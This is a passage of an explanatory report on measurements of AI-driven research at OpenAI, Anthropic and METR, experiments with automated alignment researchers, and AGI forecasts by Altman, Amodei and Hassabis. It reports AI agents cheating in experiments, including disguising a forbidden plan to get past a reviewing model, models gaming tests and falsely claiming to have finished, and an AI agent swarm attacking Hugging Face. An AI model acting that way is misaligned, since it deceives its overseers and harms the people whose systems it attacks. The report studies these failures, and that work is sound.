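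Anthropic, by contrast, argues for setting dates, calling those in its roadmap a "forcing function". Google's thresholds can create similar pressure for safeguards, but they create much less for automated alignment research because no threshold requires Google to start it.

Outsiders also find it harder to check a plan without dates, because they can see for themselves whether a deadline has passed but depend on Google to tell them whether a model has reached a threshold. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had accused the company of breaking a public commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information. Google published far more about Argon, in a 217-page report. Mowshowitz welcomed the length but complained that he often found results where he had "no way to tell what they meant".

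The anytime argument works best for measures that already exist, such as monitoring. Nobody can install an automated alignment researcher at short notice, because nobody has built one that can do the whole job. Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in their paper's limitations, writing that their approach would be stronger if it covered safety measures that automated researchers might develop. They are waiting because they can't yet tell what future systems will be good at. That uncertainty is a fair reason not to plan the details, but it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind couldn't set a date for deciding how much staff and computing power to give the work.

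## How much research AI systems could do by late 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR each published measurements of how much AI systems contribute to AI research. Almost all of these figures cover AI research in general, and the evidence on alignment research comes mainly from experiments in which agents tried to improve a score that people had chosen.

### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish alone

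OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research intern, and ten weeks later, on November 18, it published new estimates of how often its coding agents finish research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Task length also seems to matter less than it did. In March, agents' success rate on the longer tasks was 57% of their rate on the shorter ones, and in October it was 76%. If the success rate kept falling by October's proportion each time task length doubled, agents would finish about a fifth of the tasks that take a person two to four working days. This extrapolation from two points is crude, but it gives some idea of how the intern might do alone on the multi-day tasks in OpenAI's definition.

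Agents' success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run finished models. They succeeded 72% of the time when answering technical questions and 29% when building environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Building environments is probably the closest of these to everyday alignment work, since alignment researchers spend a lot of effort designing situations in which a model might misbehave.

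TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

These are success rates on the tasks researchers chose to give to agents, so 46% does not mean agents could do 46% of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The rate would rise even without better models if researchers learned which tasks agents are good at and delegated more of those, and it would understate any improvement in the models if researchers began delegating harder tasks. The new rates are estimates, as were OpenAI's earlier ones, which came from an AI classifier.

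Use of the agents grew even faster than their success rate. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September, and use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000. Infobae reports that each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. Some of the improvement in success could come from using much more computing power on each task.

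OpenAI's researchers value the agents. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's computing power. Respondents didn't have to make these trades, so their answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

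The same staff complained that agents produce "AI slop" that someone has to check closely, and thought that people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue. People's advantage may be shrinking. One researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

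### The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work.

This figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI counts how many delegated tasks its agents finish, while Anthropic estimates a share of all its research. An agent could finish every task it receives without leading any research, if a person chooses the tasks and interprets the results. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may be a poor judge of whether Claude or the person supervising it was in charge.

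Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes the estimate, thinks it agrees with other evidence. The projected dates are earlier than OpenAI's March 2028 target but a little later than Anthropic's own expectation that such a capability is plausible as soon as early 2027. But Claude's share of the work grew more than 26-fold in six months, which it can't do again, so the forecast depends on how quickly growth slows. It could slow a lot if the remaining work is mostly the kind that agents do badly.

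### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

A company could use agents everywhere without progressing much faster. METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, examined scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interviewed about 15 employees. In a report published on November 5, they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

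The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Most of the help came from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously.

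METR points out some weaknesses in the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the review and is not confident in that finding.

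Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing power or for an experiment to finish.

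In a July research note, a METR researcher tried to estimate productivity from the amount of code Anthropic's staff wrote (METR, 2026). That amount had risen about eightfold, but coding is only part of a researcher's job, and people write more code when it becomes easier. In the simplest version of the note's model, a researcher's overall productivity rises by a factor of U = 8^β, where β is the share of time they spent on coding before AI. If coding took a third of their time, they become twice as productive, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If it took half, they become about 2.8 times as productive.

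The full model has another parameter, σ, for how easily researchers can substitute coding for their other work. The researcher pointed out that its value hardly affects the answer when output has risen about eightfold. A bigger problem is the assumption that eight times as much code is eight times as valuable.

#### How METR's figure relates to Anthropic's own

METR (2026) had already found, in a May review, that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. METR said the report relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions, and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating it.

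In August, Anthropic wrote in its next risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was now less confident of this because its models scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, but it had still not reported a doubling.

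| Source | What it estimates | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Research note from METR, July | Productivity of Anthropic's researchers | More than 2 times |
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Research speed compared with having no AI help | Less than 2 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | Pace of progress | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Pace of progress | 1.7 times |
| METR's report, November | Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
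| Staff polls, October | Individual productivity, by self-report | About 12 times |

Much of the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from METR including newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that data from released models alone could be explained as one large jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

More recent data is only part of the explanation. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August report against confidential information and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

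Outsiders cannot fully check which of them is right. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing exactly what caused the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

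METR's conclusions are still more credible than a company's description of itself. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. But the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that few others have seen.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's estimate alone doesn't settle this, because it compares Anthropic's current progress with its past progress, while the policy's baseline is progress without significant help from AI. Suppose Anthropic is moving exactly twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI it would be moving at 1.2 times its old speed, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2),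 just short of the threshold. However, Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period, and the policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't reached. Because METR's estimate is so uncertain, it would be sensible to act as though Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

Other companies have not necessarily sped up by the same amount. OpenAI's internal index rose 16.4 points a year from August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the whole frontier since late 2024. However, the two indices use different benchmarks and cover overlapping periods.

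### Open-ended research

Benchmarks show whether a model can reach a known goal, but researchers also have to decide what a result means and whether it answers the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can make these judgments. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both of the study's cases. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

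The result rests on only two cases, and authors may judge someone else's answer to their question harshly. Newer models might also do better. But the result fits what OpenAI's staff reported in November, that agents can build most of an experiment but still need people for judgement. Alignment research needs a lot of that judgement.

### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Researchers have so far avoided this difficulty by giving agents alignment problems with measurable answers. Bowkis and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2026) as an example of this early stage of automation, in which people choose the measure of success and agents try to score better on it.

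One such measure, "performance gap recovered", comes from experiments in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a test and the strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75% after learning from the weak model's answers, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. An agent can try one training method after another and see immediately whether the share recovered goes up.

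In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner applied the same idea to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and power seeking. All ten already have public benchmarks. "Well-characterized" in the paper's current title is an important limit on the claim because it excludes failures that nobody yet knows how to measure.

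For each failure, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five other agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
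5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours or until they stopped improving.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. If the untrained model scored 50% and the trained one 70%, the method had closed 40% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

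The agents made progress on all ten failures. Models trained with their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The chosen methods usually still worked in longer simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, which are a better test than another similar benchmark.

#### The comparison with human researchers

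Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

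Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what a researcher normally does. The agents' winning result was also the highest of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. A fairer reading is that agents can try far more methods than people can, and people can then refine the promising ones.

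The researchers also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of problem. But people had already given a lot of guidance by deciding which failures mattered, checking the benchmarks and setting the rules.

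#### A test on a frontier model

The trial on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 is closer to what developers hope to do, because the AI doing the research, Claude Sonnet 5, was slightly weaker than the model it was trying to align. Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 solutions. The best one brought the unfinished model to 65% on the alignment tests, compared with 72% for the released version.

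That is surprisingly close for so little work. However, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not propose new training methods. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on it.

#### Cheating

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Some agents created training data that imitated the benchmark, and others disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from an attempt they identified as cheating.

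The low rate is encouraging, but it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the scoring or select only its lucky results.

### Research that people cannot check

The experiments work because the agents can use a benchmark to check whether they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy". Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even though it is hard to define exactly what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

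One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a model's alignment, because researchers have to rely on substitutes for real danger, such as honesty tests or studies of weaker models. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks are also substitutes. A higher score means a model behaves better on the tests, but someone still has to judge how it will behave elsewhere.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. In an invented example, suppose researchers begin with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, the probability is still about 33%. A developer that treated such papers as independent could be badly overconfident even if every paper were correct.

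Human researchers make both kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think that automation will make them harder to catch, because copies of one model share the same training and may have the same blind spots. Reviewers will also have much more research to read, and probably less time for each result. Agents also make errors that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

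Current models already give some reason for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can usually catch such errors today, but Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about harder work in the future. They have not measured how often errors in automated alignment research escape notice. They suggest measuring this with finished research projects whose results came out after an agent's training data ends, or by asking one agent to hide errors and another to find them.

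Their argument also affects how to read the companies' milestones. A benchmark score shows when an agent has failed to make a model more capable, but when an agent fails at a hard-to-supervise alignment task, the researchers may believe it has succeeded. A success rate like OpenAI's is only meaningful if someone can recognise success. If agents became better at writing convincing but wrong safety assessments, their measured success rate could rise while their research got worse.

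Results like Chen and colleagues' make it likely that a system meeting OpenAI's March 2028 target would be very useful for fixing known alignment failures. They are much weaker evidence that it could find unknown failures or judge whether a new kind of model is safe.

A general research milestone could make the alignment problem harder if AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research. METR's near-doubling applies to capabilities on well-specified tasks. Chen and colleagues could test a method in half an hour, but they expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days, and studying those would require many long and expensive experiments. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities.

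OpenAI has responded partly by assigning more people. From January to September 2026, documented human effort on safety and alignment rose by 77%, and the absolute increase was the largest of any of its major research areas. The increase came from both new hires and researchers who moved from other work, and growth accelerated after the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's headline success rates do not show how much of the alignment work its agents could have done instead.

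## When Altman, Amodei and Hassabis expect AGI

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis have all said when very capable AI might arrive. Their latest dates fall between 2027 and 2029, but the three men are predicting different things. Altman's dates are for superintelligence, Amodei's are for what he calls powerful AI, and Hassabis's are for AGI, which he defines more strictly than most people do.

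All three tend to say how many years away AGI is instead of naming a calendar year, which makes their forecasts hard to follow over time. Someone who says "five to ten years" in early 2025 and again in early 2026 has moved his forecast a year later, even though the wording is the same. Converting each interval into calendar dates, counting from the day he spoke, shows these shifts.

### Altman's shift from AGI to superintelligence

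On September 23, 2024, Altman posted an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, on his blog (Altman, 2024). He argued that deep learning improves predictably as developers put more resources into it, and that this had brought the world close to superintelligence. He said superintelligence could arrive in "a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024).

If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 3,000 days, Altman's estimate falls between March 2030 and December 2032. If it means 4,000, the estimate is September 2035. He gave no probability and said it might take longer.

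In January 2025 Altman wrote in another blog post that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term, but he didn't say when it would do so. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By October, though, he no longer wanted to argue about definitions and instead offered the March 2028 target for an automated researcher.

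By the end of 2025 Altman seemed ready to drop the term AGI. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who had spoken to him, told Hassabis at Davos in January 2026 that Altman had called AGI underdefined and wished everyone could agree that we had "sort of whooshed by" it on the way to superintelligence. The wording is Kantrowitz's summary of Altman's view, as transcribed by Marcus (2026) in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. According to Kantrowitz, Altman had also said that AGI was not here yet. Hassabis replied "absolutely not" and objected to people using AGI as a marketing term.

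Altman's two remarks can both be reasonable if "AGI" is vague enough, because AI may have met some definitions of it by late 2025 and not others. But once a forecaster decides that AGI has already arrived, later events can no longer prove their forecast wrong.

Altman gave a much earlier date for superintelligence at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that on the current trajectory OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", or around early 2028. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* called this the most aggressive timeline of any speaker at the event. According to CIOL's *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (2026), he added, "We could be wrong, but it bears serious consideration."

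The new date is at least two years earlier than the one in Altman's essay. The wording may explain some of the difference, since an "early version" of superintelligence is presumably easier to build than a finished one. Altman described superintelligence as AI that, at some point in its development, would do a better job than the CEOs of many companies and better research than the best scientists, according to The News International's *OpenAI Sam Altman predicts AI superintelligence by 2028* (2026). This description leaves open whether early versions could do any of this.

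In the same speech he said that by the end of 2028, data centres could hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. It would be hard to tell whether this forecast had come true, because there is no agreed way to add up intellectual capacity. Very many copies of a fairly ordinary model might also pass the threshold without any superintelligence.

Altman's evidence came mostly from science. He told Hindustan Times and other journalists that an OpenAI model had solved seven of ten research-level mathematics problems in an event called First Proof, and that models had produced new results in theoretical physics. This is good evidence that AI can make discoveries on its own when someone can check the proof, but much weaker evidence that it can run a company better than a CEO, since that work has no proof to check.

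In his most recent statement, on December 1, 2026, he gave no date for AGI. At a conference run by Amazon's cloud division, he predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027 and that what people expect AI to do would have "totally changed" by the end of that year. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) also paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI's next models will be smarter than anything else known to exist.

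It's probably safer to read Altman's remark as promotion than as a new forecast. Taken literally, it describes a superintelligence, but he was on stage with the head of a business that sells OpenAI's models, on the day the two companies announced a wider partnership, and he went on to describe tools that help people build things.

### Amodei's powerful AI

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He described it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on AI's potential benefits. Fast Company (2024) paraphrased him as saying it could appear as early as 2026, perhaps in a form similar to today's language models. Fast Company equated it with superintelligence, and Amodei's description is close to that.

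Amodei calls the AI system he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than top humans in most fields, work on its own for long periods, use digital tools, coordinate many copies of itself, and run much faster than a person. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary, lists these abilities and rates tool use as well under way, but superior intelligence, long-term autonomy and coordination as significant obstacles. Coordination has looked like less of an obstacle since July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

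At Davos in January 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) takes this forecast from another outlet, Startup Fortune. This is a lower threshold than a country of geniuses and could be reached some time earlier, since an AI could be better than almost all humans at physics and still be worse than the top physicists.

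Two months later, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan and said it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. This prediction is firmer than any in Amodei's own essays, where he writes only that powerful AI "could" arrive by a certain date.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be considerably further out (Amodei, 2026). He also asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, but that year is part of a thought experiment and not his prediction. As evidence of progress, he cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

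In January 2026, Amodei presented the interval of one to two years as what he had already written in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. But fifteen months had passed, so the earliest possible arrival had moved from 2026 to January 2027. He hadn't been wrong, since he had always allowed for a longer wait, but anyone who had taken 2026 as his best guess would have been misled.

#### What he told Dwarkesh Patel

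The following month, Amodei appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode called *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that models had advanced from the level of a smart high school student to that of a professional roughly when he expected, give or take a year or two, a margin as long as the wait he had forecast in January.

In the same interview, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years (by February 2036) at 90%. He expected it within a few years, possibly even in 2026.

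Amodei still has doubts, partly about tasks whose results are hard to verify. Developers can train a model on programming because they can run the code and see whether it works. Patel suggested that models that depend on such checks aren't truly general. Amodei replied that he already sees plenty of skills carrying over to other kinds of work, and that even if this stopped, AI would still master everything that people can verify.

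That second possibility would leave AI unreliable at much of alignment research, where results are hard to verify.

Amodei's record on short-term predictions is mixed. He once predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic, though not everywhere, and that people had read too much into the prediction. Mowshowitz thinks the prediction was clearly wrong.

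Patel also asked why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was so close. Mowshowitz agrees that the company's spending doesn't fully reflect Amodei's optimism, but thinks this is reasonable because a company growing tenfold a year can go bankrupt if it buys too much capacity and the customers come a little late. So Amodei can sincerely believe in an early date without staking Anthropic's survival on it, though the spending suggests that he isn't sure of it.

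### The request for an extra year or two

By September 2026, Amodei was calling on developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He did not want them to stop training models.

Two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly, he wrote, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm with similar motives and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between March and September 2027, sooner than Altman or Hassabis expects superintelligence or AGI. Such a takeover wouldn't require AI that is better than people at everything.

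Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Trying to align them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show the relevant problems, so extra time could now be useful. If slowing down gained "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", he wrote, and developers spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

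This passage suggests that he thinks "critical levels of capability" are close, since someone who expected them in 2045 would have little reason to ask for one more year. We can't infer a date for powerful AI from it, because those levels might come before powerful AI does.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its employees have.
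2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it could be legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The American and Chinese governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in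 his November essay, but it does not limit the pace of development.

Supporting the essay hasn't obviously slowed anyone except Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both delayed some of their work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's plans, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. These releases are weak evidence about the speed of research, since Google may have trained the models before the essay appeared.

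#### How much time the waiting periods would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's own contribution is far too small. In September he compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down when he ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström concluded in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that his comparison had been too generous, because Anthropic's trial waiting period lasts only 14 days.

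Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei asked for. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei wants the law to require, would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half.

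So the proposed law could deliver about what he asked for if there are six generations and companies don't make up for the waits by continuing research with older models. Fewer generations would mean less delay.

In his latest statements on timing, from November 30, Amodei wrote about recursive self-improvement. He wrote that "everything is happening faster" and that AI was surpassing human abilities in one domain after another. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, he also wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor without human involvement, but may be able to in the near future.

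A country of geniuses would presumably include AI researchers good enough to design the next model. If AI could not do that by the end of November 2026, then powerful AI had not yet arrived, and the earlier part of the period given in Anthropic's submission to the White House was nearly over. The rest of that period matches the roadmap's forecast of "as soon as early 2027".

### Hassabis's estimates

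Hassabis was the most cautious of the three until the spring of 2026. In early 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035, and he repeated that estimate in December in a conversation with the mathematician Hannah Fry. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 paraphrased the conversation in *Google DeepMind執行長：5到10年AGI將至、衝擊力將是工業革命10倍*. He gave the same estimate at Davos in January 2026, when it meant 2031 to 2036.

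Hassabis's definition of AGI explains much of his caution. At Davos he described it as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, "and I mean all", including the highest forms of creativity. It would have to come up with an important new mathematical conjecture, not just solve an existing one. It should also be able to invent a theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new kind of art, and have the physical intelligence of athletes. He considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" this.

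Hassabis has also suggested a test for scientific creativity. According to Free Press Journal, it would give a model only the knowledge available up to 1911 and check whether it could arrive on its own at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This is much more specific than anything Altman has offered, but a model could pass and still lack most of the other abilities on Hassabis's list. Testers would also have to make sure the training data contained no later physics.

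Hassabis's dates changed considerably within a few months of Davos. At Stanford, shortly after Google's developer conference in May 2026, he said AGI was "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". A second 鉅亨網 article, *2030年AGI倒數計時*, reports that he had become much more confident about the range and said it matched the 20-year mission DeepMind set at its founding in 2010.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' forecasts, compared the Davos and Stanford statements. The first gives 2031 to 2036 and the second 2029 to 2031, so they overlap only in 2031. Marcus agrees with what Hassabis said at Davos in January and does not expect AGI this decade.

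In October 2026 Hassabis revised his forecast again, telling WSJ Magazine that AGI was two to three years away, down from an earlier estimate of three to five. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. The quotation is his, but the two-to-three-year range comes from paraphrases by Tom's Guide, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), and Free Press Journal. That range runs from October 2028 to October 2029. No later forecast from him appears to be available.

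#### What changed and what is still missing

Tom's Guide attributes his growing confidence partly to AI agents that can carry out multi-step tasks and make decisions along the way. In May he called these agents a practice run for AGI.

The abilities he says AI still lacks have changed much less than his date for AGI. In December 2025 he named uneven abilities, made-up answers and the lack of continual learning, meaning that a model does not keep learning from new experience after training. In April 2026 he named continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. In the later 鉅亨網 article he named memory again, along with long-term planning and understanding of the physical world, and said these still needed real breakthroughs.

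Researchers may have made quick progress on these problems over the summer, or Hassabis may have seen unreleased systems that handled them better. He has not publicly explained in detail which problem became easier. Tom's Guide reports that he has also admitted choosing some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology seriously. The forecast can still be sincere, but his admission is a reason not to treat every change in his wording as new evidence.

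### Which forecasts moved

| Forecaster and event | Earlier statement | Later statement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: superintelligence, later "early versions" of it | September 2024: possibly March 2030 to December 2032 | February 2026: possibly around early 2028 | Earlier by about two to five years, for what may be an easier event |
| Amodei: powerful AI | October 2024: as early as 2026 (press paraphrase) | January 2026: as early as January 2027 to January 2028 | Later by about a year |
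| Amodei: better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, later powerful AI | January 2025: January 2027 to January 2028 (press paraphrase) | January 2026: as early as January 2027 to January 2028 | Held, although the later event is harder |
| Hassabis: AGI, 2025 to January 2026 | Early 2025: 2030 to 2035 | January 2026: 2031 to 2036 | Later by about a year |
| Hassabis: AGI, during 2026 | January 2026: 2031 to 2036 | October 2026: October 2028 to October 2029 (press paraphrase) | Earlier by about two to six years |

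Whether Amodei's forecast has slipped depends on which of his earlier statements it is compared with. He gives the earliest dates at which powerful AI might appear, while Hassabis's range sounds more like an estimate of when he expects AGI. Comparing the two directly makes Amodei look more confident of an early date than he is.

Some of the remaining gap comes from their different definitions. If a system in 2028 outperformed leading experts at most desk work, including research, and ran as millions of fast copies, but couldn't invent a new theory of physics or control a robot, Amodei could fairly call it a country of geniuses. Altman could call it an early superintelligence, since it would do better research than the best scientists, but Hassabis would have to say it wasn't AGI.

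This makes his October forecast bolder than it looks. He is predicting the most demanding of the three events, and his earliest date is less than a year after the end of Amodei's range. If he still uses the definition he gave at Davos, he should probably expect something like Amodei's powerful AI before 2028.

Hassabis and Amodei also disagree about what AGI will require. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Amodei told Patel that the lack of human-style continual learning is an interesting puzzle but probably doesn't matter, because models learn so much in training and can learn more from the text they are given. Hassabis considers it one of the main things missing. He told Fry that reaching AGI would depend about equally on scaling current methods and on new ideas.

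If Amodei is right, developers can estimate the date of AGI to within a year or two by extending current trends. Hassabis thinks the date also depends on when somebody comes up with the missing ideas, so his new one-year range seems very narrow.

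## How the alignment dates line up with the AGI dates

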